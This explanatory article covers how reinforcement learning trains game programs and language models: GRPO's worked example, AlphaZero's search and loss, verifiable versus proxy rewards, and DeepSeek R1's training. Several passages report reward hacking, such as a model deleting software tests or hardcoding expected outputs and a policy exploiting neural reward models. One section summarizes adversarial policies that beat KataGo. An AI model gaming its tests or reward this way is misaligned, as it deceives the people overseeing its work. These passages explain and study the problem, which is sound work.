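# Why reinforcement learning masters games with clear results but struggles with poems and presentations

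## What does reinforcement learning need in order to work?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to show the program how to do the task. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, and AI developers now apply the same idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

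Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every attempt. In chess, the score comes from the rules, which determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. No rule establishes whether a poem or a slide deck is good, so a developer who wants to train a model on such work must first create a way to score it.

### The training loop

Researchers call the program being trained the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible move a probability depending on the situation. One complete attempt is an *episode*, and the number it receives is its *reward*.

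*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At the start, its policy is close to random, so it switches the heater on and off without regard to the temperature, and the room swings between hot and cold. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone bring more reward, so over many episodes training makes those choices more likely, without a programmer writing a rule to heat the room when it is cold.

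A language model fits the same description. It produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, called a "word" from here on. The model computes a probability for every word that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this kind of training, treats the request plus the text so far as the situation and the next word as the move, with the reward arriving only at the end. A finished answer or sonnet is therefore one episode. Because the model draws its words by chance, the same request yields different texts on different tries. Training needs this variation because it works by comparing attempts.

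After the scoring, the training procedure changes the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine the probabilities. The common algorithms differ in many details, but as Lambert shows, their updates share one basic shape:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × (direction that makes the chosen word more probable)

The *advantage* is how far an attempt scored above or below the average attempt. A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and zero changes nothing. Comparing with the average reduces noise. If three poems score 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, an update using the raw scores makes all three more probable, including the worst, and only the small differences between the increases are informative. Subtracting the average removes the part they share.

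### A worked example

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) finds that average by having the policy answer the same request several times and using the group's mean score as the benchmark. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they generated 64 answers to each question. Wolfe describes it in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* as the most common algorithm for training openly available reasoning models.

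Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question from Lambert, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The correct answer is 77, so a checking program gives 1 to any answer whose final figure is 77 and 0 to any other. The two right-hand columns show what happens if the checker wrongly accepts answer C.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score with faulty checker | Advantage with faulty checker |
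|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the primes and reaches 77 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B: leaves out 19 and reaches 58 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| C: counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| D: adds the primes in another order and reaches 77 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |

With correct scoring, the mean score is 0.5. Subtracting it from each score leaves +0.5 for A and D and −0.5 for B and C, so the update makes the wording of A and D somewhat more probable and the wording of B and C somewhat less probable.

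With the faulty checker, the mean rises to 0.75. Answer C now has an advantage of +0.25, so the update makes the model more likely to write that 1 is a prime number. A and D get half the upward push they had before, and B gets a stronger downward push. The update can't correct the mistake because it relies only on the scores to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Here the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The division has a larger effect on lopsided groups. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is about 0.94 before the division and 3.9 after it. According to Lambert, the division biases training toward questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but leaving it out weakens the signal from hard questions with only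 a few successes.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, even because all of them are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. A policy that never succeeds therefore learns nothing from a right-or-wrong score, so developers start from a model that already succeeds sometimes. According to Lambert, training takes behaviors that work only occasionally in the starting model and makes them reliable.

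### One number for hundreds of choices

The checker looked only at the final figure, but the update applied to every word. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which choices in an episode deserve credit or blame for its result. A chess player who makes forty good moves and one blunder has the same problem if she knows only that she lost. For language models, Zhang says an answer is typically about 500 tokens long for an easy math problem and can reach 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. In both cases, the model gets a single reward at the end.

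GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Answer C listed eight primes correctly and added correctly, but under correct scoring, training makes those steps less likely along with the claim about 1. Zhang calls this "a crude approximation" but says it works for shorter texts.

It works because the errors average out across attempts. If all four answers open with the same sentence, that sentence receives pushes of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which add up to zero, or close to it if the answers differ in length. The claim that 1 is a prime occurs only in answer C, so nothing offsets its −0.5. Over thousands of groups, wording that is equally common in good and bad answers stays about as likely as before, and wording that is more common in high-scoring answers becomes more likely. Because the procedure detects only correlation, a habit that accompanies good answers without improving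 them also becomes more likely.

Other algorithms divide the credit more finely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, uses a second neural network to predict the final score from a half-written text, so it can give each word its own advantage. The DeepSeek researchers dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because a reward on the last word alone makes it hard to train a predictor that is accurate at every word. Researchers are still working on the problem. Zhang counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models in papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

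If a poem scores 6 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether it lost the other four points because of the third line or the ending. Finding out requires comparing a great many scored poems during training, so the cost of scoring each one matters.

### Learning from examples instead

*Imitation learning* does not require anyone to score the model's writing. Developers collect examples of good text and train the model to assign a higher probability to each next word in them, so every word has its own target. Language models first learn to write this way from enormous quantities of existing text, and developers usually train them further on examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning.

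Imitation suits poems and presentations in one respect, because plenty of examples exist. But in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model for mathematics and coding, DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues that models trained to copy human demonstrations can't outperform them or find better methods that no person would use. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning also teaches a model what to avoid, whereas examples only show it what to write. In the worked example, answers B and C moved the policy away from two particular mistakes.

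The score can limit how much a model improves through reinforcement learning, even though the model isn't limited by the quality of examples it imitates. If a scorer gives a good poem and an excellent one the same score, both have the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the excellent one over the good one.

### Verifiable and proxy rewards

The checker in the worked example computes a *verifiable reward*, a reward that comes from a fixed check such as the rules of a game, a known answer or a software test. Lambert gives the example of a short program that should return any requested number in the Fibonacci sequence. The reward is 1 if the program returns the right values for three test inputs, and 0 otherwise. Programmers can write a correct version in many ways, and the test will accept all of them. A verifiable reward therefore requires a dependable check but not a single correct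 answer.

Lambert contrasts the sum of primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, an idea from economics. Scoring the explanation means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive answer to compare it with. Developers therefore use a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they really want. One source of such a score is a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an answer. The training loop barely changes. Wolfe explains that the policy writes answers, each answer gets a reward and an update follows, whether the reward comes from a fixed rule or a learned model.

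A reward can be both verifiable and a proxy. "Verifiable" describes how a machine computes the score, and "proxy" describes what the score stands for. A program can count a haiku's syllables almost without error, but a correct count is a poor measure of whether the haiku is good. The Fibonacci test is also a proxy, to a small degree. It checks only three values to judge whether a program is correct on every input, so a program that merely stored those values would pass. In chess, the reward is not a proxy, because the aim is to win and the reward records who won.

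### What makes a score usable

Exactness is how closely a score follows the quality it should measure. Training can still work if the score is occasionally wrong. If a right-or-wrong checker flips one verdict in ten at random, the average update still points in the right direction, at about four fifths of its strength. Systematic errors do more harm. If a checker always accepts the claim that 1 is prime, training reinforces that claim each time it comes up, and longer training makes the error harder to undo.

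Scoring each attempt has to be fast because reinforcement learning uses so many attempts. To train R1-Zero, an early version of its model, DeepSeek-AI drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers in total. A program can compare a final number with an answer key almost instantly. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 44 years of full-time work to score them all.

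A score also has to resist gaming, because training makes any output that scores well more likely, however it earned the score. *Training Pipeline*, from a Calvin University course on AI, gives the example of a model rewarded for passing software tests, which can delete the tests or write the expected outputs straight into its program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI cites this danger as a reason for scoring its reasoning tasks with fixed rules. It found that a model can exploit neural reward models during large-scale training.

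Finally, reinforcement learning is better suited to tasks where one good answer is enough. A model can find the sum of the primes by the same route every time, but it shouldn't answer every request for a poem about autumn with the same poem, even a good one. GRPO as described here rewards each answer separately, so four copies of a good poem receive the same rewards as four different poems of equal quality. The rewards therefore do nothing to preserve variety unless the developer scores the set as a whole or discourages repetition in some other way.

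## How does a program learn chess and Go from results alone?

A program can learn a game by playing against itself, which researchers call *self-play*. It chooses the moves for both sides, the rules determine who won, and the training procedure uses the result to adjust the program before it plays again. In 1994, Gerald Tesauro described an early success, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which reached master level through self-play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, traces the method from Arthur Samuel's checkers program through TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without using human games.

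Reinforcement learning took longer to master chess than backgammon. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, lists the earlier attempts. NeuroChess won only 13% of its games against the program GnuChess. Meep trained by self-play from random settings and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games, but its designers had chosen by hand which features of a position it could weigh. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, judged positions with a formula that experts had developed over decades, a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero, which learned from game results how to judge positions, beat Stockfish.

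### AlphaGo started from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). Formulas like Stockfish's failed in Go because, as Rawat explains, the strength of a group of stones depends on the whole board.

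DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how it learned. DeepMind first trained two networks to predict human experts' moves, a fast one and a slower, more accurate one. The slower network trained on 160,000 expert games containing 28 million positions, according to Plaat. DeepMind then improved that network through self-play and used positions from self-play to train another network to estimate who would win. During a match, a search procedure combined the networks to choose each move.

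AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and used a single network. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### A network with two outputs

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position, *s*, and computes two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The list *p* contains a probability for every legal move, so it is a policy in the sense used for the training loop. The number *v* is an estimate of the final result, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If draws are impossible, a value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

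The input for Go is 17 grids of zeros and ones. According to Rawat, eight mark Black's stones over the last eight moves, eight mark White's, and one shows whose turn it is. Silver and colleagues used 119 grids for chess, because the legal moves also depend on things like whether a player may still castle. None of the grids marks a threat, a weak pawn or anything else that a chess teacher would point out.

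AlphaZero started with some built-in knowledge. Its designers fitted the network's layout to the grid of the board and gave the program the complete rules. It uses the rules to score finished games and to look ahead, which requires computing the exact position that follows from a move before judging the outcome.

### How the search chooses what to look at

Before each move, AlphaZero looks ahead with a procedure that researchers call *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search builds a tree that starts at the current position and branches into possible continuations. It does so through many short simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. Every simulation follows the same steps:

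1. Start at the current position, pick a move by the rule below, pick the opponent's reply by the same rule, and continue until the line reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once, to get its value *v* and the probabilities of its moves.
3. Go back along the line, include *v* in the average value of each move on it, and add one to each move's visit count. A value that is good for one player counts as equally bad for the other.

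Older Go programs judged a new position by playing it out to the end with fast, random moves. AlphaGo Zero instead relies on its value estimate, *v*, according to DeepMind's own account of the program, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

The rule for picking a move in step 1 has to balance two aims. The search should spend most of its simulations on moves that look strong, but it also has to check moves that it has barely examined. Rawat gives the rule for AlphaGo Zero, and *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero with a later DeepMind program, gives the same one for AlphaZero:

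score of a move = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. *P*, the *prior*, is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant *c*. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

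Suppose a position has two possible moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c = 1. The square root of 100 is 10.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value so far (Q) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Prior (P) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Visits | 80 | 20 |
| Bonus | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.190 |
| Score | 0.574 | 0.640 |

Move A has the better average and the higher prior, but the search examines B next because B has had fewer simulations. If B's average stays at 0.45, the next twelve simulations go to B, and its bonus then becomes small enough that A's score is higher again. If the new simulations raise B's average, the search continues to visit B.

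After the simulations, the program bases its move on visit counts rather than averages. A move with three visits may have a high average by luck, but it collects hundreds of visits only if that average stays high.

### Learning from the search

The program also uses the visit counts to train the network. Suppose that the search in the example continues to 1,600 simulations, and that B's average settles at 0.60 because the positions after B turn out better than the network's first guess implied. A's average stays at 0.50. The rule then gives B about 1,390 of the 1,600 visits, or 87%, which reverses the network's initial 60 to 40 preference for A. Training moves the network's probabilities *p* toward the shares of the visits, written *π*, so the next time a similar position comes up, the network will give B a higher probability before any search begins.

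The search can correct the network even though it gets its values from the same network. The probabilities *p* come from one evaluation of the current position, whereas *π* draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge. For example, the network may give a high probability to a move that loses the queen, yet correctly give a low value to the position two moves later, when the queen is gone. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead of an estimate.

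Silver and colleagues note that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Alpha-beta, the conventional search in chess programs, instead assumes the best move for each side at every step and passes the value of one final position back to the start, so a single large error can determine the search's result.

Plaat estimates that search added about 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss, so a 2,000-point lead would in theory mean 100,000 wins for every loss. Because the trained network was much weaker without search, it still had plenty to learn from the search.

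Each round of training on *π* improves the move probabilities, so the next search can run more of its simulations on better moves, and its visit shares are a better training target than the last ones. But if *v* consistently overrates some kind of position, every search that relies on *v* repeats the error. Only the results of finished games can reveal it, because more simulations of the same kind would still rely on *v*.

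### What the results teach

In a self-play game, AlphaZero runs a new search at every turn and picks its move at random, in proportion to the visit shares. AlphaGo Zero picked its moves at random only for the first 30 moves of a game, according to Rawat, and then played the most visited move. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves that the network gave a low prior. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*. Each position becomes a training example, together with the visit shares from its search and the result for the player whose turn it was.

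The training procedure then changes the network's parameters to reduce a quantity known as the *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the result and the estimate. If the network values a position at 0.5, the term is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 when the player wins and (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25 when the player loses. A single result is weak evidence about the position, because a player can lose from a good position through a later mistake. Over many games, however, the average result is the value that makes this term smallest on average. If the program wins only 60% of the games from positions that it values at 0.5, training pushes the value toward 0.2, the average of 60% wins and 40% losses. Training thus uses results from the end of games to produce estimates for every stage.

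The term −π · log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. In the example with moves A and B, the network's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 and the visit shares were 0.13 and 0.87, so the term is about 0.86. It would fall to 0.39 if the probabilities matched the shares. The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, multiplied by a small constant *c*, which is unrelated to the *c* in the search rule. This penalty keeps the parameters from growing large and makes it harder for the network to memorize particular games.

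Unlike GRPO, the algorithm that gives every word of an answer the same advantage, AlphaZero's loss doesn't directly make the winner's moves more probable. The result trains *v*, the search uses *v* to compare moves, and the comparison trains *p*. If a player blunders and wins anyway, the target for that turn will usually favor a different move, because the search compares the alternatives there. This makes credit assignment considerably easier. This comparison is possible in chess because the program can return to any position and compute what another move would have led to.

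AlphaGo Zero tested each new version of its network against the best one so far and used it for new games only if it won 55% of the test games. AlphaZero skipped this test and always played with its latest parameters.

### Games, hardware and match results

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day training run. Plaat reports that after 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis add that after 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. To play a match, AlphaGo Zero needed one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialized chips for neural networks. The version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48 TPUs.

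The score of 100 to 0 shows that a program can surpass the best human Go players without learning from human games. It doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind also gave AlphaGo Zero a single network, removed random playouts and changed the training method. DeepMind rated the version that played Lee Sedol at about 3,700 Elo points, AlphaGo Master at about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero at somewhat over 5,000. Master had also started from human games, so most of the improvement over the Lee Sedol version was possible without giving them up.

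Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer TPUs to update the network. They then matched the networks against champion programs in chess and shogi. In Go, the opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger version trained for 40 days. Each program had one minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
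|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

A hundred games at a fixed minute per move is a modest test for chess, and the team published a longer one in *Science* in 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per player per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring about 57% of the points. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero after training for 13 days on fewer of the newer chips.

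Stockfish ran on 44 CPU cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs, so the match can't show which method uses computing power more efficiently. AlphaZero seems to have won more by judging positions well than by searching many of them. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still outscored Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time.

The programs also rediscovered much of what human players know. During training, AlphaZero took up each of the twelve most common human chess openings. AlphaGo Zero found the standard corner sequences that Go students memorize, starting with simple ones, and later preferred variations outside traditional theory. It would not have learned those variations by copying expert games.

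### What makes the result such a good reward

The result of a game is exact. A checkmate between two beginners is as certain as one between two programs that no human can beat, and nobody has to understand the winning plan to record the win. This is a large part of why AlphaZero could surpass every available teacher. If the reward had come from grandmasters' opinions of its moves, a brilliant move that they misunderstood would have scored badly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has imagined a similar setup for Go, with people's judgments of board positions replacing the result. The one small exception to exactness in AlphaZero's training was that chess and shogi games that went on too long counted as draws, whatever the position.

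Scoring a finished game takes almost no computation. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 per second, and scored each one with a simple check of the rules. Playing the games kept 5,000 TPUs busy, but DeepMind could add more chips to play faster. It's much harder to get more expert judgment on that scale.

The rules of chess also determine the result correctly however the program's style of play changes. AlphaZero's style changed enormously between its random early games and its last ones, but checkmate meant the same thing throughout. A learned scorer is less dependable because it can be accurate on the kind of work it was trained on and wrong about the new kinds that a changing policy produces.

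A program that always won or always lost would learn very little from its results, even if they were exact, consistent and easy to compute. A beginner who plays a grandmaster loses every game, whether she plays slightly better or slightly worse than usual. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the program, so small improvements affect who wins. By a rough measure from information theory, a game without draws between equal players yields one bit of information, while a game that one side wins 99% of the time yields about 0.08 bits on average. The same difficulty arose with GRPO, where a group of answers with identical scores leaves the policy unchanged.

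Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, so nobody has to find one. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum, in which the tasks get harder as the pupil improves. A math problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so once the model solves it every time, the developer has to provide a harder one.

### When the points are not the race

Training can go wrong even when a game has all the qualities of a good score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made the boat-racing game CoastRunners a well-known example of a badly specified reward. According to DeepMind (2020), the aim was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the program received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to steer the boat in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

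Designers add intermediate rewards like these, which is called *reward shaping*, because a program rewarded only at the finish line may take a very long time to get there by chance. DeepMind warns that such rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer assigns a fixed value to every situation and rewards the program with the change in that value. If the value is the boat's distance along the track, the boat gains a point for every meter forward and loses one for every meter back. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a full circle then earns nothing, whereas the green blocks gave the boat points on every circle and it lost none for turning back.

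Counting green blocks is exact, takes almost no computation, and works the same way in the millionth race as in the first. But blocks were the wrong thing to count. The program became very good at hitting them, and longer training would only have made it better at circling.

Chess would have posed a similar problem if DeepMind had rewarded AlphaZero for capturing pieces. Captures often help a player win, but in several of its games against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, and a reward for captures would have discouraged those moves. Because its reward was the result of the game, AlphaZero could learn when a piece was worth giving up. The result measures what a player in a match is trying to achieve, though people also value other things in chess, such as the beauty of composed puzzles.

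### How weak players beat a superhuman program

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

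The rules of Go recorded KataGo's losses correctly, so the reward was not at fault, unlike in CoastRunners. The mistake more likely came from the games the program had played in training. Results can correct the value estimate only for the kinds of position that come up in training, and in self-play both sides share the same estimate. If it wrongly rates a doomed group of stones as safe, one side has no reason to attack the group and the other has no reason to defend it. Most such games end without testing the group, so the results don't expose the error. Random noise in the search leads to some unusual positions, but a program would need many of them, played out correctly to the end, to unlearn a consistent mistake.

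An equal opponent therefore keeps the results informative but has the same blind spots as the program. The attackers, by contrast, trained against KataGo itself, so they gained from any position that KataGo misjudged, however strange it looked to a good player.

This limits what match results can show, since KataGo had also been superhuman by the usual standard of playing strength. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it had mastered a wide range of chess. The wins are good evidence about positions that sensible players reach, but much weaker evidence about positions that an opponent sets up to confuse the program. Such positions may be rare in ordinary games and still be easy to produce on purpose.

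Wang and colleagues aimed the attack only at KataGo, but it also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to KataGo's training run. It may come from something the programs share, such as self-play or the design of their networks, but the transfer alone isn't enough to determine which.

An obvious defense is *adversarial training*, which puts the attack into the training games so that the program loses to it, receives the correct result and learns to respond. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained this way. A program can learn to answer the attacks it has met without correcting the misjudgment that made them possible, and an attacker can then look for another way to exploit that misjudgment. The rules still give the correct result for each new attack, but only after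 someone has found it and played it.

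## Does the method work on language when answers can be checked?

Reinforcement learning works very well on language when a program can check the answer, and mathematics is the clearest case. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Lambert, who helped coin the term, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use it successfully. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy called it the major new stage developers added to training that year.

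### How R1-Zero learned mathematics

With R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI wanted to see how far a language model could get without studying worked solutions. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. It then trained the model with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the reward was the sum of two scores with equal weight:

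- The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared tests.
- The format reward went to answers that put the reasoning between two markers, separate from the final answer.

Neither rule judged the reasoning itself. The model could make a false start, notice the mistake and still earn the full reward.

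DeepSeek-AI tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. When the model answered each question 16 times and the testers took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both results were far above the average for human competitors.

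The model's solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait," "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI sees this as a sign that the model developed new ways of reasoning by itself. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Still, nobody had shown the model how to go back over its work, and the rewards made it do so more often.

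Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random settings, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. That model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so training had some correct solutions to reinforce.

These scores date from early 2025 and are now out of date. A harder test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In early 2026, according to *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 38% of them with ten tries at each. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch considered the tier too easy to distinguish between the best models. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected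 the problem set in between. They also don't show how much of the gain came from RLVR, since developers change many things from one model to the next.

### What the two rules left out

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. Neither of its rewards covered these things.

The language switching was easy to fix. For R1, the finished model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In an experiment with a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and remained stable with it, though the reward made the model slightly worse at coding.

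No such count exists for the quality of a story or an explanation, so for general requests DeepSeek-AI used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, judged the pairs in place of humans. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order to offset any bias toward whichever came first. The team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that winners and losers had similar lengths, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to give answers higher scores just for being long.

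The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It found that longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that these rewards were left until last because they were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

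DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for mathematics and code. It cited the risk of reward hacking, the computing power needed to retrain the models, and the complexity they would add.

DeepSeek-AI measured the model after each stage of training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two tests of general helpfulness in the table, use an AI judge to compare answers.

| Training just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
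|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed rules | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Imitation of 800,000 examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed rules, plus preference rewards in the last 400 steps | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training with fixed rules added 15 points in mathematics but only about 6 on AlpacaEval, and the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. Getting much better at mathematics therefore did little to improve answers to general requests. The last stage brought large gains on both helpfulness tests and a small one in mathematics.

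The large gains call for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with instructions in Arena-Hard's format, and an AI judge also scored the final test. R1 may have become more helpful, but it may also have learned what AI judges like. The AIME result doesn't have this problem because answers are checked against an answer key.

DeepSeek-AI names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, it relied on examples, followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along," one example gives a plan for the theme, rhymes and surprise ending, then two four-line stanzas. A program could check the last words of such a poem, but the rest was there for the model to imitate.

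Some of the reasoning behavior R1 learned from mathematics carries over to poetry. When Lambert asked DeepSeek-V3 and R1 for a short poem about a goldfish, V3 wrote one immediately. R1 first wrote out possible images, notes on rhythm and a reminder to avoid clichés. Its poem is more elaborate, with a bowl that bends the sky and a fish that glides through myths. Whether it is better is a matter of taste, and the scoring rules used to train R1's reasoning were never applied to poems.

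### The case that progress follows checkability

Two widely read essays turn this contrast into a general claim. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his account, a task is well suited to training if:

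- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality
- the check can rank solutions, as well as accept or reject them.

A right-or-wrong check doesn't rank solutions to a single problem, but Wei points out that averaging its results over many problems gives a graded score.

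In *Verifiability*, Karpathy asks whether an AI can practice a task, which requires that it can start over, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. A language model can start a new poem at any time and write thousands in an hour, so poetry lacks only the automatic reward. Karpathy lists creative work among the tasks that lag behind mathematics and code, and says progress there has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

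Wei supports his claim with the history of AI benchmarks, most of which were easy to verify and have since been solved. But he also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't conclude from their history that AI improves more slowly at such tasks. DeepSeek's results are more useful because they compare different abilities of the same model. But in the stage with fixed rules, the model practiced only checkable tasks, so the results show that the gains didn't spread very far, but not whether direct practice at writing would have failed.

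### Checkable is not the same as cheap to check

The essays combine the question of whether any procedure can establish that a result is good with the question of whether using that procedure takes less work than producing the result. The answers can differ. Wei's examples cover several combinations of answers, and a poem adds another.

| Task | Can a procedure settle whether the result is good? | Is checking cheaper than producing? |
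|---|---|---|
| Solve a sudoku | Yes | Yes, much cheaper |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | Yes | No, it takes about as much work |
| Propose a healthy diet | Yes, with a long study | No, it takes years |
| Write a poem | No agreed procedure exists | Reading is quick, but it yields only an opinion |

Checking can take less work when the correct answer is prepared in advance. Once someone has added the two long numbers correctly, comparing another answer with the stored sum is trivial. R1-Zero's training went through the question set 1.6 times and drew 16 answers to each question each time, so each entry in the answer key was used to check about 26 answers on average.

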